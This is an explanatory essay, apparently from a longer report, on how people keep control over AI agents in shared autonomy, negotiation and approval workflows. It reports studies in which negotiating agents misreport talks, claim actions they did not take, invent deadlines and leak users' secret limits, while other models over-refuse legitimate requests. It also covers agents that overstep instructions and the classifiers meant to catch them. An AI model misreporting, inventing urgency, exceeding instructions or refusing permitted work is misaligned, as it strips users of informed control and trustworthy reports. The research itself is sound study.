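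With the table, the robot has to take the person into account because neither can move it alone. When a person steers a robot arm with a joystick, only the arm moves anything, so a robot designed purely to get the best result would ignore the joystick. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) therefore adds a penalty for each step on which the robot appears to disagree with the person. In the experiment, the better goal was worth 11 points and the worse one 10, and each step of clear disagreement subtracted 0.32, so about three such steps cancelled out the better goal's one-point advantage.

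In the experiment, 51 people used the arm to clear two bottles from a table three times. Each person chose which bottle to take first, and the researchers then set the robot to treat the other bottle as the better goal. With the adaptive robot, which could lead or follow, 9 of 16 people went for the other bottle in the last round, and 12 of 16 did so at least once. With a robot that only followed, 2 of 17 people changed bottles. People trusted the adaptive robot more than one that always ignored them. They trusted it about as much as the one that only followed, although the groups may have been too small to detect a real difference.

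The table-carrying work included two experiments on whether people's adaptability changes. In one, with 43 people, the researchers expected those who had held firm to gain trust in the robot over repeated rounds and then become more willing to switch. The results didn't support this. In the other, with 58 people, those who had held firm over the table were also less likely to give way to a robot in a corridor. Adaptability therefore seems to be partly a stable trait, so an agent could reuse its estimate of a user in another task.

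Steering of this kind can serve the user. If the left bottle is too heavy for the arm, a person who just wants a clear table is better off starting with the right one. But in the experiment, the bottles stood symmetrically on the table, and starting with the right one was "better" only in the robot's scoring. The researchers told people that the robot had "a mind of its own" but gave them no reason to prefer its bottle. Many gave way anyway and still trusted the robot. A robot that was wrong about the bottles could presumably have led just as many people, so we can't judge from their trust whether the steering was justified.

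An agent that works in words can explain itself, so it has less excuse for steering people without giving a reason. If the manager's favourite hotel will have builders on the roof in June, the agent should tell her, and repeat it if she seems to have missed it. She can then check the claim and decide how much she minds the noise. But if the agent keeps suggesting another hotel because most teams like it, it is replacing her preference with theirs.

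The model also treats every switch as the same kind of evidence. The manager may accept new dates because the agent persuaded her, because she doesn't care about the dates or because she is tired of discussing them. In each case, the agent would become more willing to press its next proposal, which might concern something she does care about. The agent would steer people who give way easily the most, whether or not it was right.

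A user who never gives way can still fail to get what they want. In simulations of the bottle task, completely stubborn users sometimes started by moving the arm straight ahead, which didn't reveal which bottle they wanted. By the time the robot inferred that they wouldn't switch, it was already close to its own choice and kept going. A manager who asks an agent for "somewhere nice" and objects only after it has reserved the rooms may have the same problem.

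### When the agent gives way

Chatbots can also adapt too much. Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, gave 266 people one of fifty controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Some people read a fixed statement, while others debated with a standard chatbot or with one that had personal information about them. Participants' opinions barely changed, but the chatbot's stated position moved towards theirs. Giving the chatbot personal information increased the changes on both sides. Either side was most likely to shift when a participant told a personal story.

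So the chatbot made most of the concessions. This makes it a poor source of advice, even though the user may look in control. If the manager says her last team loved a certain hotel and the agent drops its doubts, its agreement gives her no further reason to think the hotel is good. The agent would be more useful if it recorded her story as a preference and still pointed out that the hotel has no lift.

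The manager's preferences could still be influenced, even though people's opinions stayed stable in this experiment. People often have firm views on controversial topics, but a liking for lakes that she formed ten minutes ago is likely to be weak. Reviewing earlier research, Jiang and colleagues note that weakly held attitudes shift with relatively little effort.

### Changing the agent's plan

A user can catch an unwanted requirement earlier if the agent shows her its plan before acting on it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation, and users could take part in both stages. They could improve the results by repairing flawed plans and correcting errors during execution, but in some tasks their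 changes made the plan worse. Taking part was also mentally demanding and left people less confident in their decisions.

It also didn't teach people when to trust the agent. The researchers suggest that plausible plans misled them. A plan to "compare hotels, reserve the best one and pay the deposit" looks sensible but doesn't specify what "best" means. The manager could approve every step and still get a hotel chosen by the agent's criteria instead of their own.

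The way a user requests a change also matters. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents AMBIPOM, a planning tool that displays a plan as a diagram of linked tasks. Users can describe a change in words, and the language model rewrites either the whole plan or only the part they selected. They can also edit the diagram by hand, for example by deleting a task, rewording it or splitting it in two.

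If the manager asks for a cheaper dinner and the model rewrites the whole plan, it may also change the dates she has already agreed with her team. If she edits the dinner task herself, the tool makes exactly that change, and the model cannot reinterpret her words the way the agent did when it turned "not like a business hotel" into a limit on bedrooms. But she has to know what to change, and she may miss how her edit affects other tasks.

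Selecting one part of the plan for the model to rewrite falls between these methods. It protects the rest of the plan, but AMBIPOM deliberately gives the model only the selected tasks and their links to the others. If the train times aren't included, the model could pick a cheaper restaurant where dinner would end after the last train leaves. In a study with thirteen people from an industry research lab, users combined these methods and traded effort against control and risk. The participants used language models heavily and said they usually check the output, so people in an ordinary office might use the diagram less.

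## Unequal bargaining: agents as representatives and opponents

Once the manager and her agent have settled what she wants, the agent has to get it from a hotel that wants a higher price. The hotel may have more skill at bargaining, more information, or a greater ability to walk away. Any of these advantages can lead her to pay too much, but she can overpay without losing control, since the hotel may still be exactly the one she chose.

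### The quantities in a bargain

Suppose the manager prefers a lakeside hotel but already has a quote of $21,000 from one in the city centre. That quote is her *outside option*, what she gets if the talks fail. She would pay up to $3,000 extra for the lake, so her *reservation value*, the price at which a deal is no better for her than walking away, is $24,000. A cycling club has offered the lakeside hotel $20,000 for the same rooms, so the hotel won't take less. Any price between $20,000 and $24,000 leaves both sides better off than no deal. *Deal-breakers* are terms a party won't accept at any price. For the manager, a lack of step-free access might be one. *PieArena* (2026), which ranks language models as negotiators, treats deal-breakers as infinitely bad outcomes.

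The talks might go like this:

| Round | Hotel asks | Agent offers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25,200 | $19,000 |
| 2 | $24,000 | $20,500 |
| 3 | $23,200 | $22,000, which the hotel accepts |

The first row contains the *opening offers*. A party's *concession per offer* is the distance from its opening offer to its last one, divided by the number of offers it made after the first. The agent conceded $3,000 over two offers, or $1,500 per offer, and the hotel conceded $1,000 per offer. A party's *individual payoff* is the gap between its reservation value and the price, which is $2,000 for both the manager and the hotel. The *joint payoff* is the sum, $4,000.

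Changing the price within the range would change how the $4,000 is divided, but not the total. To raise the total, the parties need to negotiate over something besides price. If holding the event a week later saves the hotel $1,500 and costs the manager only $500 in inconvenience, the total rises to $5,000, and a lower price can compensate her for the move.

Opening offers influence what the other side considers reasonable. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites a 2001 experiment by Adam Galinsky and Thomas Mussweiler in which opening offers predicted the final price.

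These calculations don't use the finance department's ceiling of $30,000. An agent given the ceiling but not the manager's reservation value might accept $25,000, even though she would have been better off in the city centre.

### When the other side has a better agent

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded the belongings of 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they would buy and sell and at what prices. Each person's agent then had $100 to spend and traded without consulting them again. In the market whose results were binding, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people later exchanged the goods.

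Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent was equally likely to be Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. Opus sellers got an estimated $2.68 more for the same item than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic warns that the estimates may be too high if Opus agents also found better opportunities.

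People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. Participants rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That split could easily be chance, but the group is too small to rule out a real preference. Participants ranked whole bundles of goods, so they may have cared more about getting the right books than about saving two dollars on them. They also didn't know the models differed, so they had little reason to compare prices.

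The participants had very little control over individual deals because no agent checked with its user, whichever model it ran on. One participant ended up with a duplicate of a snowboard he already owned. The weaker model cost its users money, but they had no less control over their deals than the other participants did.

What people said in their interviews did affect prices. Sellers who told their agents to bargain hard got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the instruction had no significant effect. Buyers who asked for hard bargaining did not pay less. The manager may therefore influence the price more by giving her agent a figure than by telling it to be tough.

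Her agent might also do worse just because the hotel knows it is an agent. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, studied 2,234 people who played in groups of three. Each group divided 12 points, and any two players could agree on a split. All the players were human, but the researchers presented some to the others as AI. In mixed groups, the players presented as AI earned about 18% less per round. Some of the gap arose because other players left them out of agreements, but 71% came from worse terms in the agreements they joined. Describing them as delegates acting for a human hardly changed the gap. If hotel staff behave the same way, the manager will get a worse deal by using an agent, even when it bargains as well as she would.

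### Too many issues to keep track of

A person who bargains directly with an AI faces another imbalance of skill, because software can compare far more combinations of terms than a person can remember. A hotel booking, for example, involves the price, dates, meals, room types, deposit and cancellation terms, and it can be worth accepting a worse deal on one to get a better deal on another.

Parmar and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *From Overload to Convergence*, had 32 people play tenants negotiating a rental with GPT-4 as the landlord. The negotiations covered one, three, five or seven issues, with seven options for each, and each side saw only how many points it would get from each option. One issue was which utilities the rent would include. The tenant's best option gave them 110 points and the landlord 20, while their second-best gave them 100 and the landlord 35. By giving up 10 points,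 the tenant could raise the joint payoff from 130 to 135 and ask for something in return, but they couldn't see that the landlord would gain 15.

People earned a steady share of the maximum possible payoff when negotiating up to three issues, but a smaller share with five and a still smaller one with seven. With more issues, they also went back to earlier proposals more often and felt less confident in the result.

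The same people then negotiated using a display of the landlord's likely preferences. For each issue, the display starts by treating all seven options as equally likely to suit the landlord, then updates after each proposal. If the landlord first proposes option 4, the basic rule assigns a probability of 40% to that option, 20% each to options 3 and 5, and 5% to each of the other four. The full rule also adjusts for the range and consistency of the landlord's past offers. Options that are good for the tenant and likely to suit the landlord appear in brighter green.

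With the display, payoffs no longer fell significantly as the number of issues grew. At seven issues, agreements were 12.4 points closer to the best available trade-offs than without it. At one issue, the difference was only 0.09 points, as we would expect if the display helped by keeping track of complexity.

But everyone negotiated without the display first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai chose this order because people couldn't unlearn what the display had taught them. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the display shortened or lengthened the conversations. The display treats each proposal as a sign of what the landlord would accept, so an opponent that bluffs could make it inaccurate.

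In this case, the imbalance of skill affected control as well as price. The tenants could refuse any offer and could always see their own points. But with seven issues to negotiate, they accepted combinations they would have turned down had they noticed a better one that the landlord would also accept. The display restored some of their control by showing them promising options and leaving the choice to them.

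### What the agent gives away

The manager's agent may reveal her reservation value to the hotel. If the hotel learns that she would pay up to $24,000, it can hold out for nearly that much, and her payoff drops from $2,000 to almost nothing. She still gets a hotel she wanted at a price she was willing to pay. It is worse if the agent gives in to pressure and accepts $25,000, because that is above her limit and she would have refused the deal.

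Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested agents for both failures. In one example, a woman selling a used car for $15,000 tells her agent that her minimum is $12,000 and must stay secret. The agent reveals the minimum as soon as the buyer asks. When the buyer threatens to leave, it agrees to $11,500 and adds that the seller is "pretty motivated", which weakens her position further. The test also covers agents that put a secret in a written advertisement, reveal confidential facts about third parties, or refuse reasonable requests from their own user. Li and Shi included refusals because an agent that refuses everything never leaks anything.

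Of the thirteen models tested, nine failed in less than 20% of cases. Three failed in more than half, mainly because they refused legitimate requests. GPT-5, one of these three, failed in 71%. In a second set of cases, the better group leaked something in 18% of conversations and gave away a private limit in 9%.

Li and Shi also gave the agents seven rules, such as keeping fallback offers in reserve and treating the other side's claims of urgency as tactics. The rules cut one model's failures from 25% to 12% but made no overall difference within the better group, and the models that refused too much got worse. Training small models on the behaviour of larger ones didn't make both leaks and refusals rare either, so Li and Shi consider the trade-off between the two a structural limit. That seems premature, since most of their evidence comes from small models and their own training methods.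 One existing model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, failed in only 5.5% of cases on average, though its results varied a lot.

Li and Shi find a similar trade-off in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had trained the previous version in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, but found that this training contributed to dishonesty. It left the training out of Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam and worse at getting good deals.

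Language models played the opponents in Li and Shi's test, and people may find ways to apply pressure that a scripted model doesn't. Li works for Pine AI, a company whose agents negotiate bills for customers, so he has a commercial interest in the problem.

Knowing what the hotel wants may help the agent less than one might expect. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told some agents what the other side wanted. These agents understood the information early on, but it didn't reliably get them better deals. They often offered the other side something it valued without getting anything they valued in return, and the opening offers largely determined the results. Such an agent might learn that the hotel badly wants to fill a quiet week and offer to move the event without asking for a discount.

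### When the user stays involved

Li and Shi scored the agents' conduct but not the value of their deals. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied what changes when a user stays in touch with the agent during the negotiation. They added payoffs to three of their scenarios and took four more games from other research. The games included selling a bicycle, splitting $100 and dividing camping supplies. Eight models each played every game 100 times without users and 100 times with a user on one side, 11,200 runs in total. The same model always bargained on both sides.

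An agent without a user received a written description of the person's preferences and acted alone. An agent with a user talked to them privately before the game, could consult them again during it, and needed their consent to close a deal. The user couldn't see what the two agents wrote to each other. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played all the users and had precise instructions about what each outcome was worth.

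In two further versions, the user either replied to everything with a neutral message such as "I'll leave it to you", or spoke freely at the start and then did the same:

| User's part | Change in payout | Runs with misbehaviour towards the user | Runs with misbehaviour towards the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| No user | – | Not possible | 2.6% |
| Passive throughout | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Speaks at the start, then passive | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
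| Takes part throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |

The payout figures use a scale where 100 is the highest average payout either side achieved in the game. They range from a gain of 35.8 points in a simple sale to a loss of 0.7 points in a game about dividing books, hats and balls.

Agents with an active user generally bargained harder. They made an average of 5.0 offers, compared with 2.9 otherwise, and usually conceded less each time. They also presented a user's flexible wishes as firm limits in 17% of runs, versus 3%. One user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side it was "non-negotiable". This tactic was almost unrelated to payouts, while the opening offer was moderately related to them.

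In all five games where users' involvement brought significant gains, the parties divide a fixed total once they agree. One side's gain was therefore the other's loss, except where a user helped save a deal that would have collapsed. Users made no significant difference in the two games where clever trades can raise the joint payoff. If the hotel's manager were just as involved with the hotel's agent, their efforts might largely cancel out.

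The gains may also come partly from GPT-5.6 Terra's coaching. When Pan and colleagues gave an active user's agent the same description of preferences that agents without users received, the gain hardly changed, so it didn't come just from how the agent learned the preferences. Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that got worse prices in Project Deal, gained 19.0 points from its simulated user, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5 gained 1.7. In the game of splitting $100, the gain also fell by more than half when Sonnet 5 replaced GPT-5.6 Terra as the user. A real manager who knows little about hotel prices might help less than GPT-5.6 Terra did.

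### What the final approval is worth

The misbehaviour towards users matters more for control than the payouts do. Pan and colleagues counted three kinds. In 13.0% of runs, the agent misreported the negotiation or left out an important alternative. In 3.3%, it claimed to have done something it hadn't, such as sending a counteroffer. In 2.5%, it invented urgency. One agent told its user that it would close the deal unless they objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. (Some runs contained more than one kind.)

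To use a veto well, the manager has to know what she is agreeing to and what she could expect if she refused. Suppose the agent tells her that the hotel won't go below $23,200, when the hotel has never said so. She approves the price because it is correct and within her limit, but she would have told the agent to keep bargaining if she had known the truth. The agent's false report determined her decision, even though she had the final say. An invented deadline has a similar effect because it persuades her not to look any further.

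Agents made such reports most often when they had to ask for consent. When Pan and colleagues removed the consent step in a smaller set of models and games, misbehaviour towards the user fell from 13.4% of runs to 4.3%. The agents also had fewer occasions to report anything, so this doesn't mean that they became more honest. Removing the step barely changed payouts, which went from 24.0 to 22.5 points above those of agents without users. For these simulated users, almost all of the financial benefit came from the conversation before the approval.

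Letting the user read the agents' conversation didn't reduce misreporting either. Misbehaviour towards the user stayed at 13.9%. The transcript could still help users catch more misreports, because a user who reads it can see that the hotel never named a final price. But many people use an agent to avoid reading such exchanges.

It isn't clear how common this would be with real users. Haiku 4.5 misbehaved towards its user in half of its runs, while the rates for the other seven models ranged from 1.6% to 16.3% and averaged about 9%. The rates were similar when two other language models played the user. GPT-5.6 Sol, another language model, judged which reports were false. Pan and colleagues chose it because its judgments agreed well with one researcher's labels, but those labels covered only 20 negotiations.

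Misbehaviour had essentially no correlation with payouts, so the agents don't seem to have misled users to get better deals. One agent told its passive user that it would make a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead and then blamed "the system". This looks more like a mistake followed by a bad excuse than a plan. But a user who relies on the agent's report loses control whether or not the agent planned to mislead them.

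### Who can walk away

The ability to walk away affects the price through the reservation value. Suppose the city-centre hotel fills up, and the manager's next-best choice is so poor that she would now pay up to $27,000 for the lake. If the two sides split the difference between their reservation values, the price rises from $22,000 to $23,500.

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models respond to this kind of leverage. Four small OpenAI models each played both sides of a house sale in which the seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. In the basic version, people typically settled at $230,000, while the models' median prices ranged from $225,000 to $228,500. When playing the seller, some models often revealed their minimum early, against instructions.

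The researchers then varied which side had good alternatives and which was short of time. When the models also had details about the house, GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six versions, and GPT-4.1-nano's was at or close to $235,000 in all six. The price depended far more on the model than on which side was in the stronger bargaining position. An agent like this would waste the manager's advantage when she has a good alternative, and might lose her the hotel when she doesn't.

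These models are small and were already dated by 2026, so newer ones may respond better. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) describes an experiment by Chen and Huang in which language models played suppliers bargaining with human retailers. The models reproduced many patterns of bargaining between people but behaved stably only when given a minimum profit. This is another reason for the manager to give her agent a reservation value instead of expecting it to work one out.

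A weak outside option doesn't by itself take away her control. If she knows that the other hotels are poor and decides that the lake is worth $23,500, the outcome follows her judgement, although she would rather pay less. But if every other hotel were full and she couldn't cancel the event, she would have to book this hotel whatever she thought of it, and her veto would give her no control.

She also needs to be able to do without her own agent. If only the agent has spoken to the hotels, she knows her outside option only from its reports. Suppose it mistakenly tells her that the city-centre hotel is full. Her reservation value rises to $27,000, and she approves a $25,000 price she would otherwise have refused. She can guard against this by asking the city-centre hotel to send its quote directly to her.

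## Repeated deference: what happens over many decisions

When the manager asks the city-centre hotel for its own quote and the figure matches her agent's report, she has spent ten minutes confirming what she already believed. She is a little less likely to ask next time, and after a year of matching figures she may not ask at all. She doesn't have to be lazy to stop checking, because each matching figure is evidence that the agent is reliable, and she has other work to do.

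### How clean checks lead to fewer checks

Suppose she is certain to check the agent's first proposal, and the probability that she checks the next one falls by 3% with every uneventful proposal. After n of them, it is 0.97 to the power n. Suppose also that 1% of proposals are bad and that she recognises a bad one whenever she checks it:

| Proposals so far | Chance that she checks the next one | Average share of bad proposals caught so far |
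|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.74 | 88% |
| 50 | 0.22 | 52% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 32% |
| 200 | 0.002 | 17% |

The last column leaves out any extra care she might take after catching a bad proposal. But there is a 72% chance that she never catches one, because if every check comes up clean, she makes only about 33 checks (1 divided by 0.03), however long she uses the agent. With an agent that is wrong 10% of the time, that chance is only 3%. A better agent is therefore less likely to give her a reason to stay careful, but she is still better off with it because it makes far fewer bad proposals for her to miss.

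The 3% figure is invented, and checking less can be sensible. If each check takes $4 worth of her time, as in the earlier illustration of delegation, and one check in a hundred finds a bad proposal, she spends $400 worth of time for each one she catches. That is too much for preventing a wrong sandwich order, but worthwhile for saving a non-refundable deposit of several thousand dollars. In the model, however, her checking declines equally for both kinds of decision.

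She also becomes unlikely to notice a change in the agent's reliability. Suppose an update raises its error rate from 1% to 5% after the hundredth proposal. She can expect to make fewer than two more checks, with about an 8% chance that they reveal a problem. When she approves a bad proposal unread, nothing seems to go wrong, so she checks less afterwards, just as she does after a good one.

Some people may not behave like this. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) raises the possibility that people check chatbots' answers out of routine, whatever their level of trust. A bookkeeper who adds up every invoice may keep doing so even if a supplier has always been honest. For someone like that, the probability in the model would stay constant.

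### Complacency before AI agents

Human-factors researchers call this decline *automation complacency* and studied it long before language models. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) note in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that earlier research found people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks. People also pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it.

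Operators who watch a machine have to act only when they notice a problem, whereas an approval prompt requires an action every time. Research on computer security suggests that requiring people to respond to a prompt doesn't ensure that they read it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites a 2012 finding by Felt and colleagues that few users paid attention to permission screens or understood them when installing software. In 2010, Böhme and Köpsell found that people tend to accept a consent dialog without much thought if it looks like familiar boilerplate.

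Reading each approval prompt may not be enough either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a request to run a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. Inadequate user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports of trouble the paper examined. In 80, users had let actions go ahead without prompts. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt told users too little to make an informed choice, so more attention would have helped little.

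### What people approve in Claude Code

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked most users for permission by default before it ran commands or changed files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users rejected 3% of these requests, but 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

The 3% means little by itself, because an approval rate depends on how many of the requests were bad. The contrast with plans is more informative, since it shows that users object to some things. But a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, and users may reject a plan just to ask for changes. So we can't infer from the gap how many permission requests people read.

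Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers how they reviewed their agents' code and the actions their agents wanted to take. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than others, so awareness of the risk doesn't seem to be enough to prevent it. The survey can't establish that any of them had become less careful, but software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts.

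Anthropic tested how well people catch dangerous actions by hiring 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Each tester received one request to run a clearly dangerous command. The company compared their decisions with those of auto mode, in which a classifier (here, a model that judges whether an action is risky) decides in the user's place. Testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the classifier blocked 89%. The published counts imply this overlap:

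| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers caught only about 5% of the commands the classifier missed, so they were a poor backup.

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a drop of about 70%. That is not far from the 78% in the illustration. But the illustration starts with a person who checks everything, while the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even at the start, so a decline during the session can't explain most of their failures.

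Individual testers may not have become less careful, either. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who had got through 50 prompts before seeing it may have been quicker and less careful all along. The testers were also working in a test environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless requests they rejected.

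Anthropic published these results to justify a change to its own product, and compared auto mode with typical users instead of careful ones. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is more cautious. It reports that in tests the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, and concedes that auto mode is arguably a step back for someone who reviews every action carefully.

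The August article also reports on real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference supports the company's case, but users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, and flagged sessions aren't typical. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Many users are therefore starting to delegate approvals they used to give themselves.

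### Lost control or a move to monitoring?

Many users had already stopped approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops.)

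Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to watching for trouble. That makes sense for software, where users can often test the result and undo a bad change. It also fits the company's later finding that people make most of the planning decisions and leave most of the execution to Claude. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* offers a less reassuring interpretation of the same data, that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often.

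Users sometimes interrupt Claude for reasons other than catching a mistake, so a higher rate of interruption could reflect more impatience as well as closer monitoring. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user had received enough help to continue alone.

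Longer turns would also give people more opportunities to interrupt. If each prompt led to five actions for new users and twelve for experienced ones, as it did for novices and experts in Anthropic's later study, interruptions would fall from 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions. This is only an illustration, because someone can use Claude Code for months and still be a novice at a particular task. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder work, which needs more input. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are also unusually heavy users, and may have differed from the others at the start.

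Monitoring can replace approval only where intervening can still help. Once the agent has paid a non-refundable deposit, for example, it is too late. To find out whether experienced users have kept control, we would need to know how many bad actions they stop in time, which interruption rates don't measure.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, suggest that many people aren't careful even at first, although the idea of declining care assumes they are. They call it "cognitive surrender" when a person adopts an AI's answer without critically evaluating it, so that the answer replaces the person's own reasoning. Cognitive surrender is narrower than deference as defined here, since a person can also defer after checking. Shaw and Nave distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person uses a tool for part of a problem but keeps thinking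 about the answer.

The researchers ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total, using seven reasoning questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had set to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one.

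In the first experiment, people consulted the chatbot on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Overall accuracy was:

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

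The 79.8% overstates how much thinking people gave up. Without the chatbot, they got more than half of the questions wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves. Some participants may already have had the same wrong answer in mind and taken the chatbot's answer as confirmation. Others may have considered its explanation and found it convincing. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence that the chatbot misled people, though the lower figure includes questions on which they didn't consult it.

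With only seven questions each, participants had little time to develop a habit. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, looked more directly at how reliance changes. People first answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor. Some groups had an AI advisor that always argued for the right answer, and others had one that always argued for the wrong answer.

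When the researchers showed participants the right answer after each conversation, participants learned to tell the advisors apart. They trusted the helpful AI 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without this feedback, the unhelpful AI persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the helpful one. Reliance was high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

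These questions were hard to check, and students in an earlier trial got only 47% of them right. People would presumably be better at catching an obvious error, such as a hotel booked in the wrong country. Still, the results suggest that some users in the model may start with a checking probability well below 1, and that they can be careless without first seeing a long run of good proposals. Whether they ever find out about the bad proposals matters more than how many good ones they have seen.

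### Losing the skill to check

A check works only if the person checking can recognise a problem. If the manager looks at 22% of proposals and recognises 90% of the bad ones she sees, she catches about 20% of all bad proposals. If she loses some of her skill and recognises only 60%, she catches about 13%. Reminding her to look more often would then help less than it used to.

Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who used AI during endoscopies (examinations of the inside of the body with a camera). They interpret it as evidence that repeatedly deferring to AI can make doctors worse at diagnosing without it. This effect is closer to loss of skill than anything in Shaw and Nave's own experiments, which measured people's answers while help was available or on single questions without it.

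Evidence over longer periods is limited. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that studies of repeated use mostly measure whether people rely on AI appropriately, not whether they can still reason without it. A doctor who always follows an accurate system might score perfectly on reliance while becoming worse at reading medical images without it.

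Loss of skill isn't inevitable either. The same paper describes research by Riedl and Bogert in which some chess players improved with AI feedback and others stagnated, depending on how they used it. The harm also depends on which skill a person loses. The manager can forget how to use a booking site without much consequence, but if she can no longer tell a reasonable room rate from a bad one, she can't judge the agent's proposals or easily take over if it stops working.

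### Fewer and larger approvals

One remedy is to ask people for fewer decisions. In the checking model, a manager who reviews all 200 proposals catches an average of 17% of the bad ones. If software instead sends her only the 20 riskiest, and those contain 80% of the bad proposals, she checks an average of 76% of the 20 and catches 61% of all the bad proposals. She does better than before as long as the 20 contain more than about 22% of the bad proposals. If the software picked 20 at random, she would catch 8%.

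*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by modelling a reviewer who gets tired. In this model, asking the reviewer more often can make an agent less safe. But the results come from modelling, not from observing people.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Ting Yan tested fewer approvals on 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved every action. For another, a model allowed eight harmless actions and left the other ten to the user. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing between "allow", "ask" and "never":

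| | Approve every action | Model filters first | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Total time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The filter saved time but didn't improve the catch rate, although it passed all seven unrequested actions on to users for review. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone. In the checking model, reducing the number of prompts to ten raises the average chance of a check only from 78% to 88%, and a study of this size could easily miss such a difference.

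Rules did worse because people seldom used them to decide in advance what the agent could do. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. People who were asked to approve each action let through 40%. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel protected. The rules group felt no less in control than the other groups. However, Yan recruited some participants only for the rules group, so the comparison isn't fully randomised. Some of the approvals were reasonable, such as letting the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which most people in every group allowed.

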